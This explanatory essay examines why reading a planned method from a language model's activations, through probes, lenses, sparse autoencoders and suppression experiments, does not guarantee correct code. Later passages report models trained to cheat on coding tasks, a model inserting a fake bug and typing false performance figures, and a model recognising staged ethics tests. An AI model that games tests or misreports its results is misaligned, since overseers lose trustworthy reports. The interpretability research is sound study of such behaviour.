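# Why finding a correct method in a language model's activations does not guarantee that its code is correct

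## Methods, programs and the internal states of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer programs, by predicting what comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, record the numbers a model computes while it runs, called its activations, and try to tell from them what the model is about to write. Sometimes they can identify a method for a programming task before the model has written any code. Finding a correct method this way does not guarantee that the code will be correct, because a program can follow the right method and still contain errors. The activations are therefore weaker evidence about the program than they seem.

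### One task, four things

Mostly Basic Programming Problems is a collection of 974 short Python exercises. One of them is to write a function that returns the largest number one can form from a list of digits. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave this exercise to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, along with three tests: [1,2,3] must give 321, [4,5,6,1] must give 6541, and [1,2,3,9] must give 9321.

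The sentence and the three tests together make up the specification, which defines the right outputs for each input but not how to compute them.

One method for making the largest number from a set of digits is to sort them in descending order and join them. To see why this works, suppose a smaller digit *a* is to the left of a larger digit *b*, in places worth 10^p and 10^q, where p > q. Swapping them changes the number by (b − a)(10^p − 10^q), which is positive. Such a swap therefore increases any number whose digits are not in descending order, so the descending arrangement gives the largest number.

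The program, or implementation, is the text meant to carry out the method. Gemma's program differs from the wording above. It calls `digits.sort()`, which sorts the list in ascending order, then loops over the list from the back, appending each digit to a string, and finally converts the string to an integer. This is equivalent to sorting in descending order and reading from the front, so the method is the same.

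The last item is how the program behaves when a computer runs it. Given [4,5,6,1], Gemma's program reorders the list to [1,4,5,6], takes the elements at index 3, 2, 1 and 0, builds the string "6541" and returns the number 6541. In an experimental variant, the same model wrote a program that returns only the largest single digit. Python also runs this program without an error, and it returns 6.

Philosophers of computer science cut the layers somewhat finer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six, following Giuseppe Primiero: intention, specification, algorithm, instructions in a high-level language, machine code and execution. Each layer sets the function that the next one down has to realise, and each leaves room for choice. Many algorithms can meet one specification, and many programs can implement one algorithm. The entry also takes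 over a phrase of Raymond Turner's, that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing specified. Where the two disagree, the program has to change. (Turner grants that people do revise specifications, for instance when one turns out to misstate what the client wanted.)

A method, like a program, is correct only relative to a specification. If the list could contain numbers of more than one digit, such as 3 and 30, descending order would yield 303, while the other order would yield the larger number, 330. The same method would therefore be wrong under the changed specification.

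### Functional correctness

A program C is functionally correct when, for every input u that the specification allows, its output C(u) equals the required output S(u). *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) likewise treats two programs as equivalent if they end in the same output state for every input state. As that paper notes, evaluators in practice run generated code on a limited set of hand-picked unit tests, which cover only a small sample of the possible inputs.

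Even in the digits task, the choice of test inputs matters. A function that reverses its input without sorting it passes the first and third tests. It fails only on [4,5,6,1], where reversal gives 1654. Gemma's program passes all three tests, but it stops with an error on an empty list because Python cannot turn an empty string into an integer. The specification does not mention empty lists, so it is unclear whether this is a fault.

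Many specifications cover more than outputs. In programming contests, every problem has time and memory limits, and a program that exceeds either one fails. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) judged model-written programs this way in *Idea First, Code Later*. Their pipeline gives each failing program one of five verdicts: compile error, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded or runtime error. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) gives the example of a problem that calls for binary search, which halves the remaining candidates at every step. A program that checks the candidates one by one finds the right answer, but the judge marks it incorrect because it takes too long. The limits can also vary with the programming language. For one exercise on the site AOJ, a C++ program gets 1 second and 131 megabytes, while a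 Python 3 program gets 4 seconds and 655 megabytes.

A program could solve the digits task by trying every possible ordering and keeping the largest result. Four digits have 24 orderings, and the program would pass all three tests immediately. Twenty digits have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, too many to try within a contest's time limit. The method would always give the correct output if it had enough time, but under a time limit it works only for short lists.

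Excess running time can come from the method, as here, or from the code. For example, a program may sort correctly but waste time by sorting the whole list again on each pass of its loop, which the method does not require. Hadhoud and colleagues accordingly include efficiency in both problem solving (finding the algorithm) and implementation (turning it into code). They also point out that a score based only on the final program cannot distinguish failures in problem solving from failures in implementation.

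### Mistakes and slips

Psychologists who study human error made a similar distinction decades ago. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not intended to do. He called these slips, and excluded errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. In one of his examples, a driver means to stop at the fish store, and the route there is nearly the same as the route home. If the plan to turn off is not active enough at the critical junction, the driver follows the habitual route and arrives home without any fish. Norman's later article *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines a slip as an error in which the intention was proper but the results did not conform to it.

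A mistake, by contrast, is an error in the plan. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason distinguishes slips from mistakes by asking whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether they achieved what the person wanted. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who adjusts the dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even if they write the prescription as intended.

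In the digits task, returning the largest single digit would be the wrong method. A program can also fail when its intended method is right, for example if it sorts the list in ascending order and then reads it from the front. For [4,5,6,1] it returns 1456, the smallest number those digits can form. This is a miscoded solution, a faulty program whose intended method was correct. It lacks implementation fidelity, which is how faithfully a program carries out its method, including details such as loop bounds, initial values, data types and running time.

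The two kinds of error can occur together. Under Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a failure of execution is a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was adequate. A program could be written to find the largest single digit, which is the wrong goal, and also skip the first element of the list, so fixing the loop alone would not make the program correct.

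The cause of an error also can't always be identified from the error itself. *Reducing number entry errors* discusses a number with an extra decimal point, which might come from a finger hitting the key twice, from a belief that the extra point is harmless, or from an attempt to hide something. Code has the same ambiguity. If Gemma's loop ran over `range(n-1)` instead of `range(n)`, the program would drop the smallest digit and return 654. A human programmer might write that line carelessly, or because they wrongly believe that Python's `range` includes its end point. That belief is about Python rather than the method, so the program is a miscoded solution in either case.

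The word "intended" needs some care when the writer is a language model. Norman and Reason were writing about people, who could report their intentions afterwards. The nearest counterpart in a model is a method that its activations encode and its output depends on, and whether one is present in a given case has to be tested by experiment. The psychologists' distinction between plan and execution still applies to models, but their explanations in terms of habit and attention may not.

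### How a model writes code

Most current language models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes these models as taking in a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and producing new tokens one at a time. Their attention layers move information between token positions, and their multi-layer perceptrons process information within each position.

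These components are arranged in a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. At every layer, each token position has its own vector of activations, called the hidden state. Each layer adds what it has computed to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer. For a text of 100 tokens, Gemma-2-2B produces 2,600 hidden states, counting one for each layer and position. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

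A procedure outside the network then picks one token, for instance the most probable, and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and so on until the program is finished. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the program, the probability of the whole program is a product of single steps:

P(y₁, …, y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_(N−1)).

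Each token of code the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. In ordinary generation, the model does not go back to change what it has written, and it has no complete draft of the program to copy from before it reaches the end.

The method alone does not determine which token is correct at a given point. That also depends on the code so far, so the model has to choose correctly at every step. Once Gemma had written `digits.sort()`, the correct index inside its loop was `n-i-1`. If it had written `digits.sort(reverse=True)`, which sorts in descending order, the correct index would have been `i`. Both versions implement the same method, but swapping their indices makes each of them return the smallest number.

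A method can be present during this process in two forms. The first is a written plan, which the model or a person sets out in ordinary tokens before the code begins, so anyone can read it. For example, Hadhoud and colleagues had models write contest editorials before coding. The second is a plan representation, a pattern in the hidden states that encodes all or part of a method before the corresponding code appears. To find one, researchers need a readout, which is any procedure that turns hidden states into a label, a word or a score.

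### From readout to correct program

The inference from a detected method to a correct program has five links. Call the method M.

1. A readout reports M.
2. The model holds M, in the sense that its hidden states encode the method.
3. M solves the task as specified.
4. The model follows M while it writes the code.
5. The program carries out M without fault.

If all five hold, the program is correct. Each can fail even when the ones before it hold, as these examples from the digits task show. A readout may yield only the word "sort", which fits both ascending and descending order, so the researcher has supplied the rest of the method. A readout may also contain the full method even though the hidden states only reflect related words in the prompt. The model may really hold the method, but the method may be wrong for the task, as it would be for a list containing 3 and 30. The model may hold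 the sorting method but write the loop that keeps the largest digit, just as Norman's driver sets out for the fish store but drives home. Or the code may follow the method until the last detail and read the sorted list from the wrong end.

The conclusion depends on all five links, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each link held in 95 of 100 cases in which the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold in about 77 of 100. These figures are only illustrative, and the true rates differ from link to link.

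If a step in the inference from the readout to correct code fails, the program may still be correct. For example, the model might represent a different method from the one identified in the readout, such as trying all orderings of a short list, and still produce correct code. But the readout would no longer support the conclusion that the code is correct.

The links also need different kinds of evidence. Hidden states provide evidence about the first two, and about the fourth if an experimenter changes them and observes the effect on the code. The third concerns the method and the specification, so a proof like the one about swapping digits can settle it without reference to any model. The fifth concerns the program text and its behaviour on a computer, which one can examine without knowing anything about the activations that produced the program.

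## How a planned method is read from activations

A readout starts from a hidden state, and a model produces thousands of them, so a researcher first has to choose which to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices: the hidden state of the last token, which draws on all the text before it through attention, and the average of the hidden states over the response tokens. To find a plan for a program, the researcher has to read a position before the code begins, such as the last token of the prompt. An average over the response would include hidden states from when the model was already writing the code, so a readout could pick up `digits.sort()` from the finished line instead of from a plan.

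### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that answers one question about a hidden state. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Gemma-2-2B is about to sort the digits or to keep only the largest one. The input is a single hidden state h, which in this model is a list of 2,304 numbers. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a matrix with one row of 2,304 weights for each label, here "sort" and "keep the largest". Multiplying a row by h gives that label a score, and b adds a constant to each score. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into a probability for each label, p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …). These probabilities add up to 1, for example 0.9 for sorting and 0.1 for keeping the largest digit.

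To train the probe, the researcher collects hidden states from many prompts and labels each one with the method that the model's code later used. An optimiser then adjusts W and b, but not the language model's weights, until the probe gives the right labels high probabilities.

A probe can only assign probability to the labels it was trained on. If Gemma were about to try every ordering of the digits, this probe would still divide its probability between the two methods it has rows for.

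### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The output is a ranked list of tokens. The Hugging Face community article *J-Space* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would produce if every later layer contributed nothing.

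The article tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using a prompt that begins "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the top tokens are loose continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. The early layers are hard to read because later layers also change the format in which the model stores information, and W_U fits only the final format.

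### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into a small number of parts from a large dictionary. It is a separate network with two steps:

a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The first step turns the hidden state h into a much longer list a, in which ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second step rebuilds the hidden state from a as ĥ. In the standard version, training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and the total activity in a, so that most entries of a are zero for any given input. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it contributes to the hidden state.

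The output is a short list of the dictionary features that are active, with their strengths. The dictionary can be very large. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues analysed one with a million features for a single layer.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for. But the features are unlabeled, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which each feature is most active and guess what they have in common.

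### A planned rhyme

The standard example of a plan found inside a language model is about a rhyme rather than a program. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked the last word in advance and written towards it.

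The researchers broke the activations down with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the output of the multi-layer perceptrons. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether the features influenced the line, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The words before the ending also changed, so the new line still made sense.

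The suppression test makes this good evidence of a plan. The active features show that the hidden states encoded a word, and the rewritten line shows that the output depended on it. But the detected plan was only the line's last word, and the model still had to write a grammatical line that ended with it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Like the logit lens, it produces a ranked list of tokens, but it first corrects for the effects of later layers. A small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final hidden state per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier one.

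The lens uses an average of many such tables:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)].

Here h_(ℓ,t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_(final,t′) is the final hidden state at position t′, which is t or later. E is the average over all such pairs of positions and over a set of texts. The paper used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of its experiments, the paper stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer added noise. For a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B, J_ℓ would hold 2,304 × 2,304 numbers, about 5.3 million, for each layer.

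To read a hidden state, the researcher then computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

J_ℓ converts the hidden state h_ℓ from layer ℓ into the format of the final layer, norm rescales it, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when a certain pattern is present and the pattern's particular effect in that text. Averaging over unrelated texts leaves mostly the general tendency. The words at the top of the list are therefore those that the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either next or later. On the spider prompt for Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* found "Spiders" at layer 21 and at the top of the list from layers 22 to 24, earlier than the logit lens showed it.

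Gurnee and colleagues also compared it with the tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. When they read the hidden state at a line break in poems, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the planned rhymes. A lens trained to predict the next token is of little use there, because that token carries no information about the rhyme. The same problem would arise just before a program, where the next token may be `def`, the Python keyword that begins a function definition.

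The Jacobian lens also gives every token a direction in the hidden states, so the researchers could run a test like the one on "rabbit". They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

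These swaps often fail. The paper tested them on 50 factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying the animal that spins webs as a spider before giving its number of legs. Swapping the intermediate word made the model rank the matching new answer first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### When the readout is wrong about the model

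High accuracy can make a probe look more informative than it is. A linear probe on 2,304 numbers separates examples with a flat boundary, which can fit almost any division of up to 2,305 examples into two groups. Mostly Basic Programming Problems has fewer than half that many exercises, so a probe could match every label in a training set drawn from it, even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random.

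Testing a probe on new exercises rules out simple memorisation, but the probe may still be predicting the method from the prompt's wording. The hidden state at the end of the prompt contains a great deal of information about that wording, and the probe can learn from its training labels that "largest number" and "list of digits" go with sorting. It would then predict "sort" correctly on many new exercises, even if the model had not yet selected a method.

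Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself can learn. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same type of probe to predict it. The model cannot have encoded labels that were made up afterwards, so success on the control task reflects the probe's own learning. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. For programming methods, a comparable control would give each exercise a random method label and test the probe on rewordings of the same exercises.

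A probe can also predict the label from a property of the prompt that is unrelated to the method. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained probes to predict whether code would be correct, and tested how well prompt length predicted the same thing. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed. A probe for methods could also rely on length if, for example, exercises that call for sorting tended to have shorter descriptions.

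Lenses don't learn from labels, but the prompt affects their readouts too. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that merely mentioned some concept. On most trials, the concept appeared at the top of the lens readout while the model copied. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. An instruction to solve the digits task without sorting could therefore put "sort" at the top of the readout.

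The lens also shows words related to those the model has read. After a model read the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A prompt about putting numbers in order might likewise make the lens show "sort", whether or not the model was going to sort anything.

In another test, the researchers showed a model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. The researchers also used a probe for Python code, after removing the part of it that overlapped with the lens. The probe's reading hardly changed, although it changed a good deal on real Python code. The two readouts were therefore measuring different things, even though both were labeled "Python". Someone who looked only at the lens could have concluded that the model had mistaken the code for Python.

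A feature's name can be wrong too. Gurnee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on technical and scientific prose, such as passages about a graph-algorithms conference and a measurement of the Hubble constant. The Jacobian lens linked the feature's direction to words like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", so the model apparently treated the passages as fabricated. Suppressing the feature in a staged test of the model's ethics supported this reading, because it cut the number of responses that called the scenario a test from 28 out of 50 to 10. Anyone naming the feature from the passages alone would probably have called it "technical exposition".

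Words in a lens readout can be ambiguous. "Sort" could refer to the Python function, to arranging things in general or to the phrase "a sort of", and "tree" could mean a data structure or a plant. The surrounding words usually help, but the researcher still has to interpret them and may favour the method they already expect.

### Information the model does not use

Even when a readout correctly identifies what the hidden states encode, the model may not use that information. Ravichander and colleagues showed this in 2021. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property from the trained models.

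Gurnee and colleagues found that a word the lens reads from Sonnet 4.5's activations can visibly affect the output in some tasks but not in others. They showed the model passages in Spanish, without naming the language, and gave it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of them. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states, the model named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the swap had no visible effect, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish.

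Writing code might rely on the word that the lens shows, as naming an author does, or it might not, as when a model continues a passage. A researcher cannot determine which from the readout alone. A model that has seen very many sorting programs could plausibly write another without relying on that word.

The researchers also split each probe for an intermediate reasoning step into two parts. One part matched a few directions from the Jacobian lens and held only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. Most of what such a probe picks up therefore has relatively little effect on the answer.

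The opposite error also happens, when the readout misses information that the model uses. In another experiment, the model continued a text and broke the lines at about the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. So the model may be about to sort even if "sort" is missing from the readout.

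### How much a correct readout leaves open

Suppose a lens shows "sort" before Gemma writes its program for the digits task, and an intervention confirms that the code depends on it. The program can still sort in either order, read the list from either end, and cover the whole list or stop one digit early, as with `range(n-1)`.

These choices give eight programs that all sort the digits and join them, so the word "sort" describes every one. For the input [4,5,6,1], two return the correct answer, 6541, two return 1456, two return 654 and two return 145.

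More words would not necessarily help because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the lens presents its contents as a flat collection. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can see that those concepts are present but not how the model connects them. In the digits task, "sort" and "reverse" would fit a correct program that sorts in descending order and reads from the front. They would equally fit a program that sorts in descending order and then reads from the back, which returns the smallest number because the two reversals cancel out.

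The lens is also limited to concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". No single token is likely to mean "stop one place before the end of the list", so the lens cannot directly show a loop bound.

Some evidence suggests that the lens mostly cannot read details of this kind. One feature that the paper examined represents the loop variable in a loop that counts down. The lens mapped this feature's direction to words unrelated to loops. The authors group the feature with the low-level bookkeeping that a model needs to process text correctly but does not need to put into words. A wrong loop bound is usually an error in this bookkeeping.

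Small numbers are a particular problem for the Jacobian lens. When the researchers swapped one country for another in the hidden states, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. Swapping numbers at the same strength never changed the answer to match. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers without using the lens directions, or may represent them in a form that does not line up with the number tokens. In either case, the lens would be a poor tool for telling n from n − 1.

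Sonnet 4.5's computation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is consistent with this. The lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the final result 49. But replacing the 4 or the 17 with another number in the activations had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to have done the first addition in a way the lens didn't show.

### Reading phrases instead of words

Gurnee and colleagues also built two extensions for longer expressions. The template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words, including words that take several tokens. For each word, it averages the hidden states from many passages that stop just before that word, then compares this average with the averages for the other words. The oracle lens uses a second model trained to describe a hidden state in short phrases. It takes much more computation. After a rescaling, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the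 variation in the hidden states.

The oracle lens can describe a bug more specifically than the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude reads faulty code that nobody has flagged, the Jacobian lens shows the word "ERROR", which is a useful warning but doesn't identify the fault. On code that removes entries from a dictionary while looping over it, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which identify the fault and the kind of failure to expect.

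The second phrase has the wrong error type. Python raises a `RuntimeError`, not a `TypeError`, when a dictionary changes size during a loop. The mistake could come from the model reading the code or from the model describing the first model's hidden states, and the phrase alone doesn't show which. Code that tried to catch the error as a `TypeError` would miss it. Even a readout in whole phrases can describe the general problem correctly but include a wrong detail that the code depends on.

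In this example, the model was reading code that already existed. The paper also applies the lens to models that are about to write code, but for a different purpose. It tests several versions of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and an ordinary model for comparison, on 40 coding prompts. One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers with the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit and tests whether the total is a multiple of 10. At the start of the response, the readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt" for the ordinary model, and words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" for the cheating versions.

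None of the reported words describe a step of the algorithm, even though the prompt named the algorithm. This is weak evidence that the models had no plan for the code, since the researchers counted words related to deception and looked only near the start of the response. In other cases, they read the lens while Claude Opus 4.6 edited files. The lens showed "fake" as the model inserted an invented bug into a codebase, and "manipulation" as it typed false performance figures. Those words describe what the model was trying to achieve, not how its code would work.

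A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that decodes a complete algorithm from a model's activations before the model writes the code, though one may well exist because the field is moving quickly. Nainani and colleagues tested for planning on programming exercises, but they looked for the encoding of particular upcoming tokens. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes to measure how far ahead models plan and whether they consider alternative continuations. They studied artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text, not programs.

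## Whether the detected plan governs the code

A probe can predict a model's future tokens even when the model has no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but the model only has to add 2 each time. To find out whether a plan governs the output, an experimenter has to change the plan and see whether the output changes with it.

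Nainani and colleagues did this for short Python exercises. They compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which was trained only to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned version produced the sorting program for the digits task.

### Two criteria for a plan

The researchers worked with features from sparse autoencoders and counted a feature as part of a plan if it met two criteria.

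Future-Token Encoding concerns whether the feature represents a token that the model will write later. Multiplying the feature's direction d_f by the unembedding matrix, W_U d_f, gives every token a score, as in the logit lens. The feature meets the criterion if the model goes on to write one of the K highest-scoring tokens.

Precursor Influence concerns what the feature does. The experimenter subtracts the feature's direction from the hidden state at one layer and position,

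h′ = h − α d_f,

where α sets the strength, and lets the model write the rest of the program again. Three things then have to happen. The very next token changes, at least one token between it and the planned token changes, and the planned token no longer appears in the output.

In the digits task, the instruction-tuned model first writes a description of the function and then starts the code with `digits.sort()`. Just before `digits`, a feature in layer 17 has "sort" among its top tokens, so it meets the first criterion. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with `max_num = 0` instead and wrote the variant that returns only the largest digit, without ever using the word "sort". The whole program therefore depended on the feature.

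A feature can also encode a future token without influencing the tokens that lead up to it. If suppressing the feature changes the output only at the position just before the future token, the researchers call this improvisation, because the model chooses the token when it reaches that position. Gemma improvised its rhyme for "grab it" in the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme at the line break.

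Hanna and Ameisen arrived at two similar conditions. The model's representation of a planned word has to cause the model to write that word later, and also to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" meets both conditions if its representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" instead of "a".

### How the search works

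Testing every feature separately would take too long. With 26 layers and 16,384 features in each, a text of 100 tokens gives about 42.6 million combinations. (The paper puts the figure at 4.2 million, a tenth of the product.)

For each token they examined, Nainani and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction when all other features are set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. They then discarded every feature that encodes no future token and grouped the rest into clusters of about 50 features with the same layer, position and future token. They suppressed each cluster as a whole, at several strengths.

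When a cluster passed, they worked backwards through the text to find the earliest position where suppressing it still removed the planned token. Finally, they tested the other features just before that token to see which counted as improvisation. Suppressing clusters took most of the 250 hours of GPU time.

The researchers used the label "can't say" in two situations. In the first, the planned token already occurs in the prompt, so the model may be attending to it there. In the second, suppression breaks the model and the output turns into nonsense, so the planned token disappears along with everything else.

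The second situation came up in the digits program, at an index that the program's correctness depends on. The loop uses `n-i-1` to read the sorted list from the back, and features encoded the minus sign before the model wrote it. Suppressing those features made the model write `digits = len(digits)` and then rows of quotation marks. So the pipeline confirmed a plan to sort, but it could not determine whether the model had also planned the index that puts the sorted digits in the right order.

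The method also needs the finished program, because the researchers have to know which tokens came later before they can look for features that encode them. The version they tested therefore can't be used to give a warning before the model writes the code. They think an online version is possible, which would treat any encoded token missing from the prompt as a candidate planned token.

### What the plans controlled

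One exercise asks for a function that sorts pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark. The model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the second element of each pair, since Python counts from 0. Eight tokens before writing this "1", when the model was about to write the comma after `marks`, it already had features that encoded it. Suppressing those features made the model write `sorted(marks)`, which sorts by subject name. On the first test, that puts English at the front instead of Social sciences, which has the lowest mark.

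Both programs sort the list, but the detected plan also contained the number that selects the mark.

Another exercise asks for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model wrote

`(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`,

where `//` divides and rounds down. According to the paper, features already encoded the "2" in `(n + 2)` when the model was about to write the first bracket. Suppressing them made it write `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, a function that calls itself for the next smaller n and adds 1. Since the function returns 1 for n = 1, this simply returns n, so it gives 5 where the first test expects 35.

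The evidence for a plan is weaker here than in the other two cases. The paper traces the "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". In a model like Gemma, a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position. The word "tetrahedral" comes after "find", so the feature at "find" cannot encode a plan for this formula. Features at later positions might still encode one. The suppression did change the program, but a feature that responds to a common instruction word could affect the code in many ways that don't involve a plan.

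The paper's appendix, however, gives the suppressed token as "1", not "2". This may be a copying error, since the sorting example just above it has the same token and strength. If the token was "1", the case would have counted as "can't say" under the paper's own rule, because the function's earlier lines already contained a 1.

All of these plans are single tokens, not algorithms. Many formulas contain a 2, so the token "2" alone does not identify a method. The researchers could tell which method "sort" or "2" belonged to because they had the finished program.

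### Why the pass rates say little about correctness

The researchers ran the pipeline on 60 exercises and could classify the instruction-tuned model's behaviour on 24 of them, or 40%. The model planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11. They found no clear rule for when it would plan or improvise, and it could switch between the two from one token to the next.

They then gave the same 24 exercises to the base model:

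| Exercises | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (13) | 13 correct | 7 correct |
| Improvisation (11) | 11 correct | 11 correct |

The first column shows 100% because the researchers picked only exercises that the instruction-tuned model solves, so it is not evidence about planning. This selection would have excluded any exercise where the model formed a correct plan and then miscoded it. The study therefore cannot show how often a detected plan leads to correct code.

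The base model's results are more informative. All six of its failures were in the planning group, which would happen only about 1.3% of the time if the failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises. But exercises that call for planning could be harder, and the labels describe what the instruction-tuned model did, so the base model may have solved some of the other seven exercises in the planning group without a plan. The researchers also ran the pipeline on the base model and report that it still planned in many cases, but they give no count.

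Both models wrote 11 correct programs for exercises where the pipeline found only improvisation in the instruction-tuned model, so a program can be correct without a detectable plan.

### A right plan next to a wrong one

The base model's attempt at the tetrahedral numbers shows how a readout could find the right plan and still mislead. Its features encoded the "2" of the correct formula, just like those of the instruction-tuned model. But they also encoded a minus sign, which the correct formula does not contain, and the model wrote

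1 + 2(n − 1).

The base model's formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), gives the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, while the first five tetrahedral numbers are 1, 4, 10, 20 and 35. For n = 4, the correct calculation is 4 × 5 × 6 / 6 = 20, but the base model's formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The two formulas agree only at n = 1, so testing a pyramid with two layers would reveal the error.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. It must already have been able to produce that formula, but the minus-sign features prevented it. Nainani and colleagues describe the features for "2" and those for the minus sign as competing plans. A simpler possible explanation is that the suppression made it hard for the model to write any minus sign, which would rule out the wrong formula but not the right one. Either way, the features for "2" did not determine what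 the model wrote by themselves.

Someone whose readout found only the "2" would have reported the right plan for a program that fails every test. Seeing the minus sign as well would not have clearly revealed the error. The "2" appears in both the correct and the wrong formula, and the correct program for the digits task also has two minus signs, in `n-i-1`.

Language models may often hold such alternatives. Outside programming, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that hidden states retain information about correct continuations that the model does not use. If that is also true of code, a model's activations could contain a correct method even when the model is about to write something else.

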